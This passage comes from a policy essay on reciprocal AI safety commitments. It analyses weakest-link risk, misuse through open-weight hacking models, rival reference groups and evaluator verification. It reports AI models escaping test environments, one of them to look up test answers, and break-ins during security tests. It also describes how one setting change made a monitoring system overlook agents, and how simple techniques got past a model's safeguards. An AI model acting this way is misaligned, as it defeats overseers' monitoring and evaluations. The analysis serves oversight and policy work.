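A's own risk goes up by 0.9 percentage points and the total by 0.85. The total rises by the developer's own increase multiplied by the chance that all the others avoid disaster, which is about 95% here. D's carelessness therefore gives A little excuse for raising its own risk. Even if D had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, A's increase would add about 0.45 points to the total. It would add almost nothing only if the others were nearly certain to cause a catastrophe anyway. If A, B and C all used release clauses to stay just safer than D, at 4% each, the total would be 16%.

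D's large share of the risk is a better reason for the other developers to help D reduce it than to weaken their own safeguards to match. Cutting D's risk from 5% to 4% would lower the total by about one percentage point. Removing all the remaining risk at A, B and C would lower it by less than 0.3 percentage points.

Real accidents may not be independent, because developers train their models in similar ways and could share a flaw. In the extreme case, A's safeguards fail only when D's fail too. The total then stays at 5% as long as A is no riskier than D, which is the weakest-link result. The real total probably lies between those in the two rows.

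*Closing the Price of Anarchy Gap in the Interdependent Security Game* (2013) traces models of this kind to Varian and to Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal's study of airlines deciding whether to invest in baggage checks. An airline's checks also protect other airlines that later carry its passengers' bags, so the airline gets only part of the benefit and tends to check too little.

In the three-developer race described earlier, each developer takes into account only a third of the danger its own speed creates. Gan estimates that if each took all of it into account, they would cut the share of computing power they use to make models more capable from 50% to about 3%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 33%, although they would still be competing for the same prize.

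### What people do when the lowest effort decides

John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil tested the weakest-link rule in a laboratory in 1990. Each player chose an effort level from 1 to 7 without knowing what the others would choose. A player earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number in the group, minus 10 cents times their own number (payoffs reprinted in Caparrós and Finus, 2020, *The Corona-Pandemic*).

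| Own number | Lowest in group is 7 | Lowest is 4 | Lowest is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 130 | 70 | 10 |
| 4 | – | 100 | 40 |
| 1 | – | – | 70 |

Everyone does best if all choose 7, and nobody then gains by choosing anything else. But from the fourth round on, the lowest number chosen in every group of 14 to 16 people was 1. Most pairs who kept the same partner reached 7, though. In a more recent experiment that Caparrós and Finus describe, choices in groups of eight also fell quickly, with the lowest number approaching 1 and the average dropping below 2.

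Group size matters because a single low choice can spoil the result. Choosing 2 instead of 1 gains a player 10 cents if nobody else chooses 1, and loses 10 cents if anyone does. Choosing 2 is therefore worthwhile only if there is more than a 50% chance that all the others choose at least 2. If each of the others has a 90% chance of doing so, the chance that they all do is 53% with six others but only 48% with seven. The leading developers are few enough to keep that chance above 50% under the same assumption, although nobody knows whether their payoffs resemble the experiment's.

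These games support part of the case for release clauses. Under the weakest-link rule, effort above the group's minimum is wasted, so a player who drops to that minimum saves money and harms nobody. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) studies players who can bind themselves to a rule for responding to each other's choices. When the gains from coordination are small compared with the cost of effort, a promise to match the lowest effort among the other players never does worse than any other rule, provided that no other player's rule responds to higher effort with lower effort. A player who makes this promise can aim for an effort of 7 without the risk of being the only one to choose it.

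But dropping to the minimum also makes recovery harder. If one player chooses 1 while the others stay at 7, that player can raise its payoff from 70 to 130 by joining them. Once the others have also dropped to 1, moving to 7 alone would cut its payoff from 70 to 10. So a developer could use a release clause without adding any immediate danger and still remove the careless rival's reason to improve. The clause would avoid this if it also required the developer to restore its safeguards as soon as the rival raised its own, and if the rival believed that the developer would do so.

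Researchers have found several ways to keep groups from falling to low effort. *One-shot exogenous interventions increase subsequent coordination in Denmark, Spain and Ghana* reports that a single outside appeal or instruction improved later coordination in a minimum-effort game. *Compromise or Alternation?*, a broader review of coordination games, finds that talking beforehand raises payoffs and that volunteer leaders can help by signalling what they will do. According to Caparrós and Finus, financial incentives and advice from earlier players also help.

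In an experiment by Arno Riedl and colleagues, players who could exclude others from their group were able to reach the best outcome. Developers can exclude a careless rival from a shared research programme, but that doesn't prevent the rival's model from causing harm.

Developers could more easily copy an experiment in which players formed teams. A team formed only if everyone who wanted to join confirmed. Each member then proposed a number, and the rules set the whole team to the lowest proposal. Players confirmed about 90% of the time, and the lowest number was typically between 4 and 7. That is far better than 1, but the rules of the experiment enforced the team's number, and a voluntary pledge has no such enforcement.

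All of these players wanted the group to reach 7. In Caparrós and Finus's theory of players with different interests, the outcome without an agreement cannot rise above the level that the least interested player would choose alone. An agreement can raise it only if that player joins, which it will do only if the others compensate it. Large differences can help, because a player that cares far more than the rest can afford the payments. If the weakest-link rule applied to AI, the most worried developer or government should consider paying for the least careful developer's safeguards.

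### Which rule fits which threat

| Threat | Closest rule | Does a careless rival make it safe to lower one's own safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of a model by outsiders | Weakest link, among models that can do the job | Largely, once attackers can freely use an equally capable model |
| Theft of model weights | Weakest link if one theft is enough, otherwise closer to a sum | Only for models no better than those already available |
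| Loss of control of an internal system | Independent accidents | No |
| Neglect of defensive research | Best shot or sum | No, a rival's neglect makes the work more valuable |

### Misuse through the easiest available model

If one model refuses to help with a cyberattack but an equally capable one agrees, the attacker can use the second. The danger then depends on the least protected model that can do the job.

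In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong hacking skills. Z.ai first gave it to trusted partners and soon afterwards let anyone download it. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that in tests by the security firm Irregular, the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm has recorded for an openly available model.

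*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic published the paper and competes with Z.ai, but a US government centre had separately rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

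For attacks that GLM-5.3 can carry out, an unprotected Claude model of similar ability would add fairly little danger. Z.ai cannot recall the model files it has released, so a careful developer may reasonably treat this rival's behaviour as fixed. The premise behind a release clause is soundest in this situation.

Even here, some attackers won't switch to GLM-5.3. Running a model this large requires expensive hardware or a company willing to host it, and an impulsive user may try only the chatbot they already have. If 80 of 100 would-be attackers switched and the other 20 gave up, safeguards on the popular chatbot would still stop 20 attacks.

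In April, about four months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) on its own. Defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that Z.ai's model built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, so the gap on that test had nearly closed by then. If Anthropic had relied on its old footnote to release Mythos Preview early because a rival was about to catch up, defenders could have lost part of their head start.

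The extent of the harm done by the careless release is less clear. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who pointed out on 6 October that, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to the model. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. But a month is a short time, and victims often cannot tell which model an attacker used.

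### What Moonshot's filtering achieved

In October, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI removed cyber-related data and practice tasks from the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept general coding data and tasks, according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026). According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot had not set out to teach the model to hack, and that ability came from security content in its general training data and security tasks in its later training.

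Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, which covers recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to take control of the program. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives results for four models:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
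| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the filtering | 90.5% |

Filtering lowered the Kimi model's score by 9.5 percentage points, but an attacker choosing between these models can switch to DeepSeek's and solve 85.7%, only 4.8 points less than the unfiltered Kimi model would have solved. Attackers would have lost the same 4.8 points even if Moonshot had cut its model's score to zero. To reduce what attackers can solve any further, DeepSeek would have to filter its model too.

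The same figures show how far a release clause could safely go. If Moonshot had promised to lower its score to 81%, it could have stopped at 85.7% without giving attackers anything better than they already had, at least on this test. Any higher score would have added to the danger. A careless rival therefore justifies weakening safeguards to the rival's level at most, and only for the skills that the rival's model has.

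Moonshot went further than that without any promise from DeepSeek. It may have had other motives, since China had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools a week earlier and the White House had accused Moonshot of using banned chips.

Moonshot also explained its choice by comparing its model with those of rivals. It aims not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights. According to Maier, Moonshot said K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Under that principle, Moonshot can release a more dangerous model each time Anthropic or OpenAI advances.

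Comparison with closed models is a poor way to judge how dangerous an open model is. An attacker can run K3.1 Pro privately and retrain it, whereas a company that hosts a closed model can refuse requests, watch for abuse and ban accounts. An open model can therefore be the most useful model an attacker can get, even if it is weaker than every closed one. Moonshot rightly responds that open models also help defenders, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review, but open models are still easier to misuse than closed ones.

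### Theft of model weights

A thief who would accept any frontier model will probably target the developer with the weakest security. *Multidefender Security Games* (2015) explains that strong security at one organisation can push an attacker towards another. If one theft is enough for the thief, and a rival's weights are already easy to steal, the other developers add little danger by relaxing their own security.

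Both conditions are hard to meet. A state that has stolen a rival's model may still want the leader's better one. A badly protected rival might also avoid a theft, and then each developer that relaxes its security gives the thief another chance to steal a model.

*Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) models an attacker with resources *Y*, who wins by breaking into any one of *n* equally exposed targets, and a defender with resources *X*, who must protect them all. The defender succeeds with probability *X*/(2*nY*) if *X* is less than *nY*, and 1 − *nY*/(2*X*) otherwise. With twice the attacker's resources, the defender succeeds 75% of the time with one target but only 25% with four. To get back to 75% with four targets, the defender would need eight times the attacker's resources. Developers guard their own weights separately, so the exact numbers do not apply to them, but a thief still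 does better with more targets.

Nobody needs to steal an open-weight model, because anyone can download it. A developer could therefore relax security for an old model that is no better than an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3 without giving a thief much. Stealing the developer's newest model would give a thief more, because no equivalent is available to download. A thief can also run a stolen model without the developer's filters and monitoring, so weak security undoes good protection against misuse.

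### Loss of control and defensive research

An AI system that escapes its developer's control can do harm whether or not a rival's system has escaped too. Besides the break-in at Hugging Face, *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) mentions similar escapes that Anthropic and independent researchers had disclosed by mid-August. Constantin notes that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment to look up the answers online.

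OpenAI's agents and Kimi K3 were both trying to do better on a test, so similar training may have caused both escapes. If so, the accidents are less independent. But careful monitoring at one developer can still catch an escape that a careless rival would miss, so the total risk should be much closer to the middle row of the earlier table than to the weakest-link row.

A developer that relaxes its internal safeguards because a rival has done so therefore adds nearly all of its own extra risk to the total, and hurrying to keep up adds more risk. Gan distinguishes the danger of using a capable model from the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows, and a developer creates both dangers itself.

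A rival's neglect is a reason to do more defensive research. If one developer finds a reliable way to detect that a model is deceiving its users and publishes it, every developer can use it, including those that did no research. This is the best-shot rule, under which everyone has to rely on the next best result if the most capable team stops because its rivals contribute nothing. The search for software vulnerabilities is closer to a sum of everyone's efforts, since different teams find different flaws, and each flaw repaired makes attacks harder whichever model the attacker uses.

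Varian's result on free riding suggests that the developer that cares most may do most of this work. That may be unfair, but it isn't a safety reason for the developer to stop. A matching clause, or payments from the other developers, could spread the cost without reducing the research.

The premise of a release clause therefore holds only for protections against misuse that a rival's available model already makes possible, and against theft of weights that are no better than those anyone can download. OpenAI's clause comes closer to staying within those limits than Anthropic's old footnote did, because it applies only after a rival has released a system. But one safeguard often protects against several threats. If a developer cuts outside testing from thirty days to ten because a rival's model already helps hackers, the testers also have less time to find out whether the developer's own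 model tries to escape.

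## Which rivals count?

What a reciprocal commitment requires of a developer depends on the conduct of certain rivals, called the reference group. A careless company can lead the developer to loosen its safeguards only if the developer counts that company as part of the group. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each describe their reference group in a few words and name no members.

### "Another", "all" and "relevant"

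The release clause in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) refers to "another frontier AI developer", so one rival is enough to trigger it. The announcement does not specify how close to the frontier that rival must be.

Anthropic's appendix on competitors describes the relevant rivals differently for each duty. Anthropic must delay if it leads and "no other competitor" is close, match its rivals' care if "all competitors" at its level are careful, and try to copy a better safeguard if just "a competitor" has one.

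A single careless company has much the same effect under OpenAI's "another" as under Anthropic's "all". It lets OpenAI lower its safeguards, and it frees Anthropic from having to delay until it matches the careful companies. The more companies count, the more likely it is that one of them is careless. If each has a 90% chance of being careful, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are careful is 73% for three companies, 53% for six and 28% for twelve.

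Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says that some safeguards benefit society only if "all relevant organizations" provide similar protection, but it does not specify which organisations are relevant. In practice, Google compares models rather than companies. When it decides whether a model that people could misuse is safe enough to release, it also considers other publicly available models, including those from companies it would never call competitors. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google judges that its own release adds little risk.

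Google does not list this comparison among its reasons for releasing a model that could automate AI research. That fits the earlier conclusion that a careless rival can excuse weaker protection against misuse but not against loss of control. Google's rule for protecting model weights is looser, because Google may judge its security adequate if it matches that of other models with similar capabilities or risks. Google does not specify which models it will use for the comparison.

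### The four developers again

In the earlier example, developers A, B, C and D scored 90, 80, 70 and 30 for their safeguards. A, B and C then adopted a rule that required them only to stay five points above their weakest rival. The table changes only the reference group.

| Whom A, B and C compare themselves with | A | B | C | D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest of all rivals | 35 | 35 | 35 | 30 | 33.75 |
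| Median rival | 75 | 75 | 70 | 30 | 62.5 |
| Weakest rival other than D | 75 | 75 | 70 | 30 | 62.5 |

A's rivals score 80, 70 and 30. The median is 70, so A may drop to 75, and so may B. C's median rival scores 80 at first and 75 after A and B have dropped, so C may never go below 70. The average ends up only five points lower than before anyone had a release clause.

A median works only while careless developers are a minority. If two more developers score 30, A's rivals score 80, 70, 30, 30 and 30. The median is then 30, and A, B and C all fall to 35 again. This could easily happen if Chinese developers count. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three frontier developers in the United States with a changing group of dozens in China. The median rival of an American company could then be a Chinese one with few safeguards.

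The choice matters even more for a matching clause. Suppose A, B and C promise to match their rivals as long as every rival scores at least 70. If D counts as a rival, nobody has to do anything. If D doesn't count, and matching means matching the highest score, B and C must both raise their scores to 90.

### How far behind the others are

Most disputes about who counts concern Chinese developers and open-weight models, and the two groups overlap a good deal. Researchers usually measure a model's lag by finding when closed models first did equally well. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) did this with an index from Artificial Analysis, counting only closed models that the public could use. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists comparisons on Epoch's own indexes, including one for hacking. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) used METR's data on the length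 of tasks each model can complete.

Two government bodies ran their own tests. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short hacking tasks and a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) used nine benchmarks, two of them non-public, in five fields.

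| Open-weight model | Source | Date | Ability | Time behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | Raschka | 3 December 2026 | General | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo (US) | Raschka | 3 December 2026 | General | 177 days |
| GLM-5.3 (China) | Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Leading open models | Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (China) | AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
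| Leading open models, average since January | Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (China) | CAISI | May 2026 | Five fields | 8 months |

Estimates of the lag vary partly because of the choice of tests. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, so the private ones are probably a better guide.

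A model can also be close behind on average but lack a particular skill. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, the model was 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it failed in all 41 tasks to achieve the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The best models succeeded in 20 on average. Kimi K3 did complete the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. Whether Moonshot was a close rival in July therefore depended on the kind of attack.

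The line between the leaders and the rest is not obvious either. On Epoch AI's general index in May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156.2, Meta's Muse Spark 155.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 151.6. Meta's model scored closer to Moonshot's than to OpenAI's. The margins of error for all five overlap, so this index alone could hardly provide the "clear evidence" of a lead that Anthropic's appendix requires.

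None of these tests directly measures whether a model can automate AI research, the ability that matters for Anthropic's two duties to delay. If the lags in that ability were the same, which developers count would depend on what Anthropic means by "soon", since the appendix gives no number. No developer in the table would count if it meant six weeks, while all of them would if it meant eight months.

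### Chinese developers and open-weight models

The case for counting Chinese developers is that American businesses already use their open-weight models. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that this use is widespread because the models are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as capable as frontier models.

The committee also found that much of China's apparent progress comes from capabilities extracted from American models. It wants Congress to back American alternatives, so it has a reason to play down what Chinese developers achieved themselves. But if the committee is even partly right, an American developer has some control over how close its Chinese rivals come to matching it. A company that does little to stop others from training on its models' answers helps a careless rival catch up, and could then cite that rival to justify weaker safeguards. A release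 clause could rule this out by requiring the developer to show that it had tried to prevent such copying.

Open-weight models are a problem for a clause that says "all", because their safeguards are easy to get around. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a few hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. A developer that publishes a highly capable model would therefore struggle to show that it has contained the risk of misuse, unless it had removed the dangerous skills during training, as Moonshot partly did. If Anthropic counted such a developer among its rivals, Anthropic's duty to match careful rivals would be suspended for as long as those weights were in circulation.

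For some threats, these developers should count even though they are months behind. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 used public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working one-click attacks, for about $1,000 each. The attacks are no less harmful because a closed model could have built them six months earlier. The lag matters mainly because it gives defenders time to prepare.

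### Hidden, small and state-run rivals

Companies also keep some models for internal use, and Raschka warns that developers may have reached a given score earlier with models they had not released. A rival that judged Anthropic by its public releases would have underestimated it for roughly the two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

OpenAI's clause does not cover internal models. That is sensible for misuse, since outsiders cannot use an unreleased model unless they steal it. Anthropic's appendix covers any highly capable model that a competitor has developed. This is the better choice for a duty to match, because a company with a model that automates AI research would use it internally first. But Anthropic then has to judge models it cannot test.

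A rival with weak safeguards may have few customers. That does little to reduce the danger from misuse, because attackers look for the model that suits them, and they may prefer a cheap one. AISI estimates that one long attempt at its simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's models from late 2025 and early 2026, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But a careful developer loses little business to a rival with few customers, which undermines the fourth premise of the marginal-risk argument, that the developer would fall behind if it kept its safeguards.

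A secret state project is the hardest case. No developer could get strong evidence that such a project was careful, so counting it as a rival would permanently cancel any duty that depends on all rivals being careful. If it were not counted, companies might hold back while a government went ahead. Amodei rejects a pause partly for this reason, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

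It is also hard to separate companies from the state. The House Homeland Security Committee describes open-weight releases as a deliberate Chinese strategy supported by state money. An annex to its report covers Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, and the Chinese military's cyber force.

Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry suggest another way to treat a state project. A developer's security should be able to stop the strongest plausible attacker outside any credible safety regime, but members of such a regime need not guard against theft by each other. A state that stays outside therefore makes the required security stricter for everyone else, whereas under a release clause the same state would make it looser.

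### Who decides, and what a developer gains

Each company decides for itself which rivals are close. At Anthropic, the designated safety officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", and the company concedes in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies. OpenAI doesn't say what evidence it would accept.

| Commitment | Effect of counting more rivals |
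|---|---|
| OpenAI's release clause | More chances to lower its safeguards |
| Google's comparison with other models | A lower estimate of the risk it adds |
| Anthropic's duty to delay as leader | The duty is less likely to apply |
| Anthropic's duty to match careful rivals | One careless rival is more likely to cancel it |
| Anthropic's duty to copy a better safeguard | More safeguards to copy |

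A company that wants as few constraints as possible would therefore count rivals broadly in every case except the last. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, it could have cited the developer's estimate of a two-month gap to argue that a careless rival was close, and CAISI's estimate of eight months to argue that it didn't need to study DeepSeek's safeguards. A clause could prevent this by requiring the company to publish one list of rivals and use it for every purpose.

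Commercial pride should give a developer some reason not to count rivals too broadly. A developer that invokes a careless rival has to tell its customers and investors that the rival's product is nearly as good as its own, and probably cheaper. This should be less of a deterrent once everyone knows that the gap between the products is small.

### Four ways to fix the group

The simplest solution is a list of names that the developer publishes with its policy and updates on fixed dates. Anyone can check it, and the developer cannot add a careless rival on the day it wants to release a model. But such a list goes out of date quickly. Gul notes that hardly anyone had heard of DeepSeek before it wiped $1 trillion off American technology shares in early 2025.

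A capability test would adjust automatically. For example, a rival could count if its best model was at most 90 days behind. Moonshot would have counted on 4 November, when it published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 64 days behind. It would have dropped out on 1 December, although its model had not changed. Measuring the lag once, on the day of release, would avoid this. It would not help with internal models, and a company could still choose the test that produced the result it wanted.

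Market share is a good measure of whether a careless rival can take a developer's customers, but it measures danger poorly. It excludes internal models and state projects, as well as much of the use of open-weight models, because people can run their own copies. The House committee found that much American use of Chinese models is hard to track.

An outside body could decide instead. Anthropic thinks third parties should ideally determine which developers have to argue that their systems are safe, and should spare small companies unnecessary work. This would remove the company's conflict of interest, but the body would still miss some models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary framework reviews some closed frontier models for cyber risk and apparently does not yet cover open ones. An American body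 would also have little power to make a Chinese developer show it an unreleased model.

Whoever decides, a separate group of rivals for each threat would work better than one group for all of them. For help with hacking, every publicly available model would count, whoever made it, but only for the attacks it can carry out. For automated AI research, only the few companies close to achieving it would count, and a careless one among them would not release the others from their commitments.

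## Can developers tell whether their rivals comply?

A developer that breaks a reciprocal commitment gains until its rivals find out and respond. If that takes too long, the threat of a response won't deter it. In the repeated games described earlier, each player saw the other's last move before choosing again, but frontier developers often cannot see what their rivals are doing.

### How long a breach can stay hidden

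Suppose two developers play the prisoner's dilemma every month. Whether they cooperate depends on five quantities:

- *T*, the temptation, is what a developer gets in a month when it weakens its safeguards and its rival does not.
- *R*, the reward, is what each gets when both keep their safeguards.
- *P*, the punishment, is what each gets when both have weakened them.
- *L* is the number of months a breach stays hidden.
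- *δ*, the discount factor, is what a payoff next month is worth today as a share of the same payoff now.

A developer that keeps its safeguards gets *R* every month. One that cheats gets *T* for *L* months and *P* in every later month, because its rival then weakens its safeguards for good. Counting later months for less, cheating is worth an average of *T*(1 − *δ*ᴸ) + *Pδ*ᴸ per month. Keeping the promise is at least as good if

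*δ*ᴸ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. The threat then works if a breach stays hidden for up to 13 months at a monthly discount factor of 0.95, but only up to three months at a factor of 0.8.

Rivals have much less time to detect a breach if one lead could end the race. A 20% chance each month that one developer wins permanently cuts the discount factor from 1 to 0.8, because rivals may never get to punish a breach. Cheating also becomes more tempting, because it brings a chance of winning. If that raises *T* from 5 to 21, the bound rises to 0.9. Rivals must then detect a breach within two months if the discount factor is 0.95, and even one month is too late if it is 0.8.

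*Cooperation Under Network-Constrained Communication* (Mordo, Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2025) studies a game with a fixed number of rounds in which an alarm about a breach takes time to spread. The players' agents don't know which round they are in, so they can't wait and cheat in the last one. With the payoffs above, the paper's condition guarantees that cooperation is possible over 12 rounds if the alarm takes up to two rounds, but does not guarantee it if the alarm takes three. Over 24 rounds, the alarm can take up to six. The condition can never hold if the alarm takes as long as the game.

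Under a release clause, a single false alarm could also lead both companies to lower their safeguards. If there is a 5% chance each month that one of two honest developers wrongly concludes the other has cheated, they have only a 54% chance of getting through a year without a false alarm.

### What outsiders can see

Rivals can read a developer's safety framework and the system cards it publishes with new models, which describe the tests it ran. They can also try to get past the safeguards on a public model. To learn anything else, they depend largely on risk reports, outside reviews, leaks and incidents.

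A risk report can state a conclusion that outsiders cannot check. METR (2026) found that the discussion of automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a survey of how staff used the model, which METR considered weak evidence partly because of its sample size and wording. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not published, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

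Incidents reveal weak safeguards only after they have failed, and sometimes no one notices the failure at first. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) notes that Anthropic did not at first detect several break-ins by its own models during security tests. A rival is unlikely to have detected them sooner.

Laws add some information, but slowly. As Charnock and colleagues describe, California requires developers to send a state office summaries of the risks from their internal use of AI, every three months by default. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor once a year, so a breach just after one audit could stay hidden for twelve months. In the example, detection after twelve months is barely soon enough with a discount factor of 0.95 and far too late with 0.8.

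To check whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down, outsiders would need to know about the models it uses internally, its training plans and its computing power, which are the things they see least. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive.

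METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic raised concerns, according to NPR, about how close the leading companies are to AI that builds more powerful models on its own. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers speed up. Rivals can learn from the assessment that Anthropic is speeding up, but they have to trust METR about how good the evidence is.

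The records that would prove a developer had kept any reciprocal commitment about the pace of AI may also show its rivals how to go faster. Developers therefore need someone who can inspect the records and report only whether the commitment was kept.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's, are meant to verify compliance. Amodei calls embedding them the key step in verifying any promise to pace AI development and compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. He wants them to check whether a company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models.

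METR tried this first, in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, changing a single setting made the system mislabel an agent's activity, so the monitors were much less likely to check it. METR thought this flaw would have been "highly non-obvious" to someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. METR also found a bug that had left some agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within a day.

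The next attempt was more restricted. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not query the model involved and had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the work and its terms.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since let evaluators in for longer. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that Anthropic gave the METR team equipment and workspace in October and kept the right to require redactions of some sensitive findings. METR will publish its risk assessments. Other chief executives, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella, have expressed general support for embedded evaluators, but Anthropic and OpenAI appear to be the only frontier developers that have hosted any.

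Apollo Research is studying at OpenAI whether models could covertly work against their developers, under terms that Mowshowitz quotes. OpenAI may ask the evaluators to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. The evaluators can publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, they may report the refusal and explain how it limits their conclusions.

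The right to describe these limits may prove very important. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, possibly too far for Apollo to reach a conclusion. If the report is inconclusive, rivals would have to decide what that means. Under OpenAI's release clause, doubt about a rival should keep the safeguards in place, because OpenAI has to confirm that the rival lacks comparable ones. Under Anthropic's appendix, the same doubt removes the duty to match careful rivals, because that duty requires strong evidence that they are careful.

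### Who pays the evaluators

An evaluator that depends on a developer for money has a reason to soften its findings. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, therefore calls for evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies they assess and no payment that depends on their findings. It also calls for full editorial control, direct contact with the company's board, protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues even if their report is unflattering.

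Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so it has more to lose from a quarrel with a leading developer than a nonprofit like METR does.

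Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, raises a different problem because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. That is a good sign of independence, but Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

### What evaluators could tell rivals

So far, rivals seem to learn only what the public learns. Under a reciprocal commitment, evaluators would need to tell them very little more. If Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to wait fourteen days before using a new model for research, an evaluator at each company could check the usage records and report whether the company had waited. Neither company would have to reveal how it trained the model.

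Current evaluators have mostly done other work, such as testing monitoring systems and looking for signs that models deceive people. Charnock and colleagues include checks on pacing commitments in an appendix of possible future uses. The checks could cover limits on computing, releases or the use of AI to speed up research. Evaluators would need the relevant internal records and access to the technical staff responsible.

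Such evaluators would also have to report faster. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter. That is frequent for an audit, but if a developer broke its promise the day after a report, rivals might not hear of it for three months, plus the time the company takes to request redactions. With a discount factor of 0.8, the example allows only three months in total. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use, but that reason doesn't apply to news of a broken promise. The evaluators could notify the other signers of a breach within days and publish the details later.

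Charnock and colleagues also discuss exit clauses, which let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish their findings. These clauses might persuade a reluctant company to take part, but in a reciprocal agreement the other developers should treat a withdrawal as a warning.

### Watching the chips

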